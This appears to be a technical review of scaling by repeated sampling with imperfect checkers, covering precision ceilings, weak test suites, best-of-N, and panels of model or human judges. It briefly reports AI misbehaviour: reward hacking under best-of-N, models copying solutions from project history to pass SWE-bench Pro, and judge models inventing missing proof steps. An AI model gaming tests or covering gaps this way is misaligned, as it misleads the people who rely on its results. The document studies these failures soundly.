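Iyengar derives the chance of success for a system that draws N candidates and returns a random one of those the checker accepts. If the checker accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. For a given task, let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, τ the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. (The earlier formula for precision wrote s for the true acceptance rate, but here s has another meaning.) The probability that a candidate is correct and the checker accepts it is

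a = τp,

and the probability that the checker accepts a candidate, right or wrong, is

s = τp + f(1 − p).

If candidates are independent, the checker accepts at least one of N with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others the checker accepts, so a random choice among them is also correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the chance of success:

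(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, this approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*. The table shows two tasks with the same checker, which accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones.

| Candidates | Coverage if p = 0.2 | Success if p = 0.2 | Coverage if p = 0.02 | Success if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% | 87% | 16% |
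| 1,000 | almost 100% | 69% | almost 100% | 16% |

The ceiling equals the precision given by the earlier formula, so it is lowest where correct candidates are rarest. When the checker accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is correct are multiplied by τ/f, which is 9 here. Odds of 1 to 4 on the easier task become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 on the harder task become 9 to 49. Reaching a 90% ceiling on the harder task would require reducing the false acceptance rate from 10% to about 0.2%.

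Rejecting correct candidates does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, it only means that the system needs more samples, but if f is positive, it also lowers the ceiling. For example, halving τ to 0.45 on the easier task lowers the ceiling from 69% to 53%.

### Adding a model can lower accuracy

Adding a model's candidates never turns a solved task into an unsolved one if the checker is perfect, but it can if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 10% of the time, with the same checker as before. With many samples, A alone succeeds with probability 0.54/0.58, or 93%. B alone succeeds only half the time, because the checker accepts as many wrong candidates from B as correct ones.

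If the system adds an equal number of candidates from B and chooses at random among all accepted candidates, its success rate is (0.54 + 0.09)/(0.58 + 0.18), or 83%. The loss of ten percentage points occurs because wrong candidates from B sometimes displace correct ones from A. The budget is not the cause, since adding B's candidates takes no samples away from A.

On another task, B may be the only model that can succeed. If A is never right and B is right 30% of the time, the ceiling is zero for A alone, 61% for the equal mixture, and 79% for B alone. Adding a model can therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others, and the system usually cannot determine in advance which kind of task it has.

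### Why small budgets are safer

With only a few candidates, the checker may not accept any wrong ones. Iyengar compares an imperfect checker with one that accepts the same correct candidates but no wrong ones. Their results can differ only if the imperfect checker accepts at least one wrong candidate. If each of N candidates is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a wrong candidate with probability f, the probability of this is at most Nf(1 − p), the sum of the probabilities for each candidate. The loss from false acceptances is therefore at most Nf.

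For example, if f is 0.001, a system that draws ten candidates loses at most one percentage point. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. The loss can then be severe on very hard tasks. Suppose p is 0.0001, τ is 0.9 and the system draws 10,000 candidates. It would succeed 59% of the time without false acceptances, but only 8% of the time with f = 0.001. If p is zero, the ceiling is zero for any positive f.

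### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed the ceiling with real test suites in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which programs were really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

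Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. Drawing more samples does not shrink this share, so it sets a ceiling on accuracy. For many of the weaker models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, so they could not have matched it with any number of samples.

A few tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. It is debatable whether some of these programs are wrong, because the tasks often do not specify what should happen in unusual cases.

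According to the formula, drawing more samples never lowers the chance of returning a correct program, but it can still do harm if a wrong program is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, zero for returning nothing, and a penalty of c points for a wrong program that the checker accepted. Under this scoring, returning an accepted program is worthwhile on average only if precision exceeds c/(1 + c). If c is 4, precision must exceed 80%, so neither task in the first table would be worth attempting.

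With a penalty of c = 4, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though sampling was treated as free. The first few samples solved most of the easy tasks. Later samples went mainly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. Higher penalties sometimes reduced the best number to zero, while low penalties made it much higher for some models, including Code Llama. The penalties were assumptions, so the experiment does not give a single best number for real software.

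Weak tests also affect larger tasks and newer models. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It added tests for code that the existing ones did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches to find further gaps. Among the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests, 19.78% failed the stronger ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

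Stronger tests can reject correct programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to guard against this. Language models look for wrong patches among those that pass, and an input that exposes the fault becomes a new test. The test stays only if it accepts the reference solution and every patch that the models did not label wrong. The labels are imperfect. Two people each reviewed 15 patches that the models had labelled wrong, and one agreed with only 10 of the labels and the other with 12.

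### Wrong answers from stronger models pass more often

Iyengar repeated the analysis of HumanEval and MBPP and found that the false acceptance rate rises with a model's ability. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and false acceptance rate was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

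The two analyses measure different things, although Iyengar presents this one as a replication of the 2024 result. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises. Both can happen because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but its wrong programs are more likely to be nearly right and so pass the tests. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's. If the tests also accept every correct program, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

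The false acceptance rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the test suite, and developers need to measure it again when they change the generator. This dependence also affects the case for mixing models. If the rate in the earlier example were 0.3 for model A and 0.02 for model B, each model alone would have a ceiling of 82% or 83%, and mixing them would do almost no harm.

If a checker gives scores, its users can correct for this difference by setting a separate passing score for each generator. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B using 19 reward models. With the same passing score for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the reward models. When Iyengar instead set each generator's passing score so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under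 only nine, about what chance would give. The reward models had tended to give all of the larger model's answers higher scores, right or wrong. This correction isn't possible with a test suite that only passes or fails a program, because there is no passing score to adjust.

### Test suites that reject correct programs

Test suites can also reject correct answers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

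An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Some of these tasks have tests that miss part of the requested feature and so accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%. Other tasks can reject correct work because they have misleading instructions, leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, or insist on one way of writing the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions asked for one space and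 the hidden test required two, so a program that followed the instructions would fail.

Two other checks found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. Some tests required a class name that the instructions did not mention. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve checked 30 random tasks and put wrongful rejections at 24% and wrongful acceptances at 8.5%. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark and used a language model to decide which patches were correct.

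Stroebl and colleagues argued that wrongful rejections are less serious than wrongful acceptances because the system can keep sampling until a correct solution passes. They added that a checker might reject every correct solution to a task, but did not know whether this happens in practice. The task with the two spaces suggests that it does. τ is zero for programs that follow that task's instructions, so any program that passes has departed from them, and more sampling will not help.

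Models sometimes pass tasks that were flagged as broken. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which is higher than the share of tasks left unflagged in either review. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. The Decoder also reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the correct solution from a project's history.

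### Choosing the highest score

A common way to use a reward model is to return the highest-scoring candidate, a method called *best-of-N*. Emadi distinguishes this kind of selector from a checker, which accepts or rejects candidates one at a time. A selector returns a candidate even when all of them are bad.

More candidates can make best-of-N less accurate. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and a reward model sorts its candidates into three groups.

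| Score | Share of candidates | Share of the group that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 6% |
| High | 20% | 75% |
| Very high | 1% | 20% |

A high score usually indicates a good answer, but the reward model scores a few unusual answers far too high. The next table compares best-of-N, which breaks ties at random, with a rule that picks at random among all candidates whose score is high or very high.

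| Candidates | Best-of-N is correct | Random accepted candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 10 | 63% | 66% |
| 100 | 40% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 72% |

With ten candidates, the highest score is usually high, and best-of-N works well. With 1,000, some candidate almost always scores very high, so the system returns one of the answers that the reward model scores least accurately. Iyengar proves that the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the precision at the top of the score range as N grows. If the highest scores were the most reliable, best-of-N would have a higher ceiling than a random choice among accepted candidates.

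Choosing the highest-scoring answer helped in one software test. In Iyengar's test, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent wrote patches for SWE-bench Verified, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With 16 patches per task, choosing the patch with the highest estimate solved 4.4 percentage points more tasks than using the best of three fixed passing scores. The test stopped at 16 patches, so it does not rule out a decline with more patches.

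Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used a reward model called OASST on GSM8K and found that accuracy first rose with the number of candidates and then fell, while the score of the returned answer kept rising. This is known as *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. It does not always occur. In the 2024 experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the accuracy of choosing the top-scored candidate levelled off instead.

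### A more cautious use of scores

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a bound for a single task. Each output has a true quality between 0 and 1, which the reward model estimates with an average squared error of ε² over the generator's outputs. They compare best-of-N with an ideal system and use a number C to describe how much more often the ideal system gives good outputs than the generator does. If the ideal system draws from the generator but keeps only correct outputs, C is 1/p. Once N is large enough, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

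C log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²).

The term C log(1/ε)/N reflects the risk that no good output is among the candidates, and it shrinks as N grows. The term √(Nε²) reflects errors in the scores, and it grows with N. For example, suppose the generator gives a bad output with probability 1/N. That output is likely to appear among N candidates, but it is rare enough that the reward model can overrate it by √(Nε²) and still have an average squared error of only ε². If it gets the highest score, best-of-N returns it. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow at about the rate of √(Nε²).

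The best N balances the two risks. For C = 64 and ε = 0.001, the best N is about 1,600 and the shortfall is about 0.04, ignoring constants and logarithms. The smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee is about √(Cε²), or 0.008.

To reach that limit, Huang and colleagues designed a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It first draws N candidates and uses their scores to calculate a cutoff λ. It then gives each candidate the weight

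max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β controls how cautious the method is, and λ is the value that makes the weights average one. Finally, it draws new candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one accepted, or one last fresh candidate if it accepts none.

Candidates with higher scores are more likely to be returned. Best-of-N can make a rare output up to N times as likely as it was under the generator, while InferenceTimePessimism can make it at most about 1/β times as likely, however large N is.

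In the example with three groups, suppose the scores are 0, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.1. The cutoff is then one third. The method never accepts low-scoring candidates, makes high-scoring ones 4.7 times as likely, and makes very high-scoring ones 6.7 times as likely. With enough samples, it is right 71% of the time, and drawing more samples does not lower that accuracy.

In exchange for this protection, the method's bound requires more samples, about 8,000 in the numerical example. The best value of β also depends on C and ε, which developers usually do not know. In the experiments, accuracy hardly fell as N grew for any fixed β, but good results depended on choosing β well. Best-of-N can also come close to the limit if the generator gives every good output a reasonable probability and developers choose the right N.

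### Dividing a budget

An imperfect checker makes it harder to decide how many samples to draw and from which models. Iyengar proposes a planning method called SPLIT. It first uses a pilot set of tasks with known correct answers to estimate how difficult the tasks are, how often models fail together and how often the checker makes mistakes. It then uses the success formula to compare ways to allocate the budget.

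Iyengar calibrated the method on half of the tasks in each dataset and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell short of the best choice in hindsight, averaged over several budgets. The simulated checker accepted 90% of correct candidates and, on average, 10% of wrong ones. The real checker used the public tests from CodeContests.

| Approach | MATH, simulated checker | CodeContests, simulated checker | CodeContests, real tests |
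|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| Strongest model only | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Equal split among all models | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

In all three columns, an equal split did worse than using only the strongest model. This can happen even with a perfect checker, but the risk is greater when the checker accepts wrong answers from weak models.

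The large loss on MATH from using only the strongest model is partly an artefact of the budget. One sample from Llama-3-70B needs about eight units, so with a budget of four units this approach returned nothing. A developer would have used the smaller model, as SPLIT did. With real tests on CodeContests, SPLIT's advantage over the strongest model was not statistically significant.

The figures also exclude the costs of running the tests and the pilot. Emadi warns that omitting costs a real developer would pay can bias a study towards one way of spending a budget.

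How strict the checker should be depends on the number of samples. With a single patch per task on SWE-bench Verified, requiring an estimated probability of at least 0.5 lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and there was no second patch to fall back on. SPLIT used no checker for one patch, a lenient passing score for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

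Developers can also save samples by stopping at the first accepted candidate. If the system chooses at random among accepted candidates, more samples on that task cannot improve the result. On CodeContests, stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success rate. Using the saved samples on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small because no model could solve most of the tasks, and the public tests rarely accepted wrong programs.

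Predictions of success based on coverage alone can be far off. When Iyengar used a power law fitted to coverage to forecast success with real checkers, the forecasts were off by 6 to 24 percentage points. The success formula did better on programming tasks. On CodeContests, its average error was about two points, compared with 2.8 for a power law fitted directly to the success rate, though the power law predicted best-of-N more accurately. Both approaches need a pilot that resembles later use. When Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, every method greatly underestimated the coverage of newer systems.

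## Can a panel of models or people replace a perfect checker?

With a single imperfect judge, accuracy stops at the precision ceiling however many candidates the system draws. Asking several judges about each candidate may help, since some may notice errors that others miss. The judges vote on whether to accept a candidate rather than on what the answer is, so a panel can also assess proofs and essays.

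Suppose three judges each accept 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, their mistakes are independent, and 20% of candidates are correct. The result depends on how many judges must accept a candidate.

| Acceptance rule | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Any of the three | 99.9% | 27.1% | 48% |
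| Majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 90% |
| Unanimous | 72.9% | 0.1% | 99% |

A majority does better than one judge on both kinds of error. Requiring unanimity rejects almost every wrong candidate but also more than a quarter of the correct ones. Accepting a candidate if any judge approves it makes sense mainly as a first screening before a stricter check. These results depend on the judges being independent. If the three judges always gave the same verdict, every row would match the first.

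### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. Let each of k judges have an error variable that is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose each variable has variance v, and any two have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρv. The variance of the panel's average error is then

(kv + k(k − 1)ρv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

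For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of votes*:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

A panel of k judges counts as k independent votes when ρ is zero and as a single vote when ρ is one. For any positive ρ, the number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, so at ρ = 0.25 a panel of any size counts as no more than four.

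The formula describes how much the average error varies, which does not fully determine how often a majority is right. In both pools of models from the earlier four-task example, every pair of models has a correlation of zero, so each pool has three effective votes. But if the models were judges giving yes-or-no verdicts, the majority would be right on one item in four in the first pool and three in four in the second.

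### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first statement in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

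All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of those 51 pairs, so 9.1% of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong.

The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. A simulation with independent judges predicted 94%. The simulation kept each judge's typical mistakes and allowed for harder items, but it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Some items may be hard for models but easy for people, and shared errors on those items would count as a lack of independence.

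On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, the best judge scored 95.5% and the panel scored 92.7%. But finding the best judge requires labelled examples.

Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation. It averaged about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. For six of the judges, removing that judge alone improved the majority vote.

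Kohli estimates that panels of people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets, based on ten human labels drawn at random for each item. The comparison favours people, because the label most people chose was treated as correct. A mistake shared by most of the 100 people would count as right, and any model that avoided it would count as wrong. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models had only 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguous items do not fully explain the models' low figure.

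### When all the judges accept a false claim

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied unanimous acceptance of false claims, the most dangerous result of correlated errors. Their main panel had three small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The models judged factual claims, some of which the researchers had made false by changing a number or a name.

Zhou and Lin first looked only at false claims that GPT-4o recognised as false, to exclude the most obscure ones. All three judges accepted the same 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers, 3.1 times the rate expected from their individual error rates if the errors were independent. They all accepted the same 3.1% of the claims with altered names, which was 18 times the expected rate.

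The next table covers all the claims, including those that GPT-4o got wrong. It gives averages over ten random test sets, each with equal numbers of true and false claims. The precision figures follow from the two acceptance rates.

| Altered detail | Acceptance rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Majority | 58.1% | 42.7% | 58% |
| Number | Unanimous | 27.3% | 20.1% | 58% |
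| Name | Majority | 63.9% | 11.9% | 84% |
| Name | Unanimous | 39.4% | 3.5% | 92% |

For altered names, requiring unanimity raised precision but rejected many true claims. For altered numbers, it cut the acceptance rates for both true and false claims by slightly more than half, leaving precision unchanged.

Giving the judges a trusted reference for each claim made far more difference than changing the rule. With references, the same three models, deciding by majority, accepted every true claim and no false ones. The test was favourable because each reference directly contradicted the altered detail, so the judges only had to compare two short texts.

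Scientific claims were a harder test. The three judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims without references, and none when given passages from the relevant papers. Some correlation between their errors remained. Using larger models did not remove the problem, since a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the same 190 claims without references. By majority vote, this panel accepted 44 of the false claims at first, and 2 after it received full abstracts for the claims it had accepted.

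References have to contain the right evidence. When Zhou and Lin found references with a simple keyword search, the panel's acceptance of false scientific claims fell from 21.1% to 1.6%, but its acceptance of true ones also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%. Agreement with a reference doesn't rule out a fault in the claim's own logic, and references can even do harm in such cases. With claims that contradicted themselves, the majority accepted 1.3% of the false ones without references and 13.8% with them.

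Some systems ask for a further check only when judges disagree, so they cannot catch a mistake that all the judges make. In the test with altered numbers, such a system accepted 20.1% of the false claims, the same ones that all three judges had accepted. Zhou and Lin therefore propose first testing a panel on labelled claims. If the panel's shared errors exceed set limits, the system uses references to check every claim the panel accepts.

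### When asking again makes things worse

A system can also ask for several judgements of the same candidate and follow the majority. Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this lowers the precision ceiling. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one call accepts correct and wrong candidates, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the rates for a majority of k calls. By the earlier formula for precision, the ceiling for a given share of correct candidates falls as the ratio Fₖ/Tₖ rises. Using k calls instead of one therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when

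Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

In other words, majority voting must multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This can happen because a majority vote returns the judge's more likely verdict more often than a single call does. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 75% of the time, a majority of nine calls accepts it 95% of the time.

The table extends an example from Iyengar in which 40% of candidates are correct. For 60% of the wrong candidates, a single call to the judge has a 0.75 probability of accepting each one. For the other 40%, that probability is 0.05. In case 1, the judge always accepts 90% of the correct candidates and always rejects the other 10%. In case 2, each call accepts any correct candidate with probability 0.6.

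| Calls | Wrong accepted, both cases | Correct accepted, case 1 | Precision, case 1 | Correct accepted, case 2 | Precision, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 90% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 90% | 54.1% | 64.8% | 45.9% |
| 9 | 57.1% | 90% | 51.3% | 73.3% | 46.1% |
| Unlimited | 60.0% | 90% | 50.0% | 100% | 52.6% |

In case 1, more calls can only add false acceptances, so precision falls. In case 2, more calls also help accept correct candidates that a single call often rejects. These two effects almost cancel at three and nine calls, and precision rises clearly only with many more.

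Iyengar tested the condition on public data from eight judge models, treating each call as the verdict of a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026, so the condition held. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

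The extra calls did little practical harm beyond wasting money. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved, and the measured success rate changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the condition did not hold. Nine calls multiplied false acceptances by 0.75 and true acceptances by 1.07. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and success improved by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64. But when each call took as much compute as generating another candidate, always using nine calls was worse than never using more than one.

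### Where panels have helped

Proof grading gives more encouraging results. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* tested four smaller open models and two frontier models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected.

The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. In one case, a model repeated a faulty step and endorsed it. In another, a model invented a missing argument instead of reporting the gap. A coding agent found 12 prompts that each directed the model to look for errors in a different way. With these prompts, GPT-OSS-120B identified the error at least once in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone.

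But rejecting a proof after any objection would be far too strict, because individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A second search therefore looked for a panel that balanced accepting wrong proofs against rejecting correct ones. The chosen panel makes 12 calls to one model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls approve it.

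With this panel, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on the ProofBench dataset rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than that of the frontier models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a second dataset, its accuracy was about the same as theirs. The model also became more consistent, giving the same verdict three times in a row on 92.0% of the ProofBench proofs, up from 76.8%.

The researchers searched for the prompts on 200 proofs and used 400 held-out proofs to choose among the best panels, so those 400 were not an untouched final test. The more convincing evidence is that prompts tuned only on GPT-OSS-120B also improved the other three small models. Variety among the prompts also mattered, since repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the mixed panel for both models in a further comparison, even with the most favourable threshold. Merging the prompts into one long prompt was no better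 than using an ordinary prompt.

The resulting panels are still far from perfect. On a set of 1,000 graded proofs, the GPT-OSS-120B panel accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% of flawed proofs. If one candidate proof in ten were correct, about 41% of the proofs the GPT-OSS-120B panel accepted would be correct.

A judge from another developer may have prevented false announcements in Xu, Zheng and Han's *VIVA LA VIDA* (2026), an experiment with automated proof search. The system worked on the open problem of what share of the exchanged bits an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Earlier work had placed the answer between 3/5 and 2/3. The system would announce a solution only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved the proof.

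Twelve attempts reached the judges. Gemini approved three, all claiming that the answer was exactly 2/3, and GPT rejected all three. With Gemini as the only judge, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert examined these three proofs, although Xu and colleagues still consider the problem open. Gemini had generated ten of the twelve attempts itself, so the experiment cannot show whether the second judge had to come from a different developer or whether any second opinion would have sufficed.

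The same experiment shows how requiring unanimity can fail. In 10 of the 12 cases, Claude returned an error or an unreadable reply, and the system recorded it as a rejection. A correct proof could not have passed in those cases, and nothing alerted the operators. Xu and colleagues recommend recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection.

### Giving better judges more weight

A simple vote gives good and poor checkers equal weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes Weaver, a system that weights checkers by their estimated accuracy. In the experiments, 33 reward models and judge models assessed answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Individual checkers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting based on correct labels for the whole dataset beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but weights learned from labels for only 1% of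 it did much worse.

Weaver gets around the shortage of labels by using agreement between checkers. It turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful checkers, and examines how each pair votes. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, and suppose checker i accepts correct answers at rate tᵢ and wrong ones at rate fᵢ. If two checkers' votes are independent once the answer's correctness is fixed, the covariance between their votes is

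π(1 − π)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ).

Checkers that can tell correct answers from wrong ones tend to vote together, because their votes all depend on whether the answer is correct. With at least three such checkers, the covariances between pairs of checkers' votes are enough to estimate how well each one tells correct answers from wrong ones. Weaver estimates π, the proportion of answers that are correct, from a few labelled examples and then combines the votes with Bayes' rule.

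Kohli's results cast doubt on the independence assumption. Suppose two checkers each accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. An acceptance from either one triples the odds that an answer is correct. If the odds start even, two independent acceptances raise them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the second checker copies the first, the true probability is 75%. Copying also makes the two checkers agree more often, so the method may overestimate their accuracy.

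In its developers' tests, Weaver nevertheless raised Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy to 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics tasks, slightly above the 86.7% of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained specifically for reasoning. The developers then trained a much smaller model on Weaver's combined scores, which kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

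Iyengar's analysis of the released scores found less uniform results. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judge models. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

### People as judges

Researchers usually measure judge models against human verdicts, but people also miss errors. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people to grade 5,062 proofs written by six language models. The graders had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Most of the problems came from high-school competitions, so the results may not apply to research mathematics.

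Two people graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%. This is close to the lowest error rate that fits the data. The graders disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs, and on each of these exactly one of them was wrong, which alone gives an average error rate of 4.8%. Any proof that both misjudged adds to that figure without reducing agreement. If both had been wrong on 5% of the proofs, each would have had an error rate of 9.8%, and they would still have agreed 90.4% of the time.

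Most disagreements came from errors that one grader overlooked, so clearer instructions could not have resolved them. The models' output was little help, because only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

The grading took four weeks. Dekoninck and colleagues do not give the time per proof, but graders averaged about 430 verdicts each, or 15 a day, though workloads varied. The researchers designed the process to be quick because graders could not spend hours on each problem. After several hundred proofs, they also began to show graders a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that pointed out possible faults. Graders said this made them faster and more accurate. The summaries could also have led them to repeat the model's mistakes, but their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly.

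The researchers then compared the judge models' verdicts with the human verdicts on 292 proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs in a single pass and on 90.8% when the majority of five passes decided. Majority voting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement from 85.4% to 88.1% but slightly lowered GPT-4.1's, from 61.4% to 60.8%.

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs about as well as people. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of these 292 proofs, compared with 90.4% for people. The comparison is indirect because the human figure comes from the proofs that two people graded, not from these 292. Both figures also measure agreement with a human verdict that may be wrong. If human verdicts are wrong 5% of the time and GPT-5's errors are independent of them, GPT-5's accuracy is about 94%, against 95% for a person. That difference is smaller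 than the margin of error for 292 proofs.

Three of the four models in this comparison were least accurate when judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were right on 79.4% of its own proofs and 91.6% of those by OpenAI's o3. This is a reason to use a different model as the judge, although choosing one from a different developer does not guarantee that the two models' errors will be independent.

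The researchers also tested whether a judge model could pick the best of several proofs. For each problem, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and then selected one, and people graded the result. Without selection, a single proof was correct 26% of the time. Selecting a proof that o4-mini had labelled correct, or the one it scored highest on a scale from 0 to 7, raised this to at most 36%.

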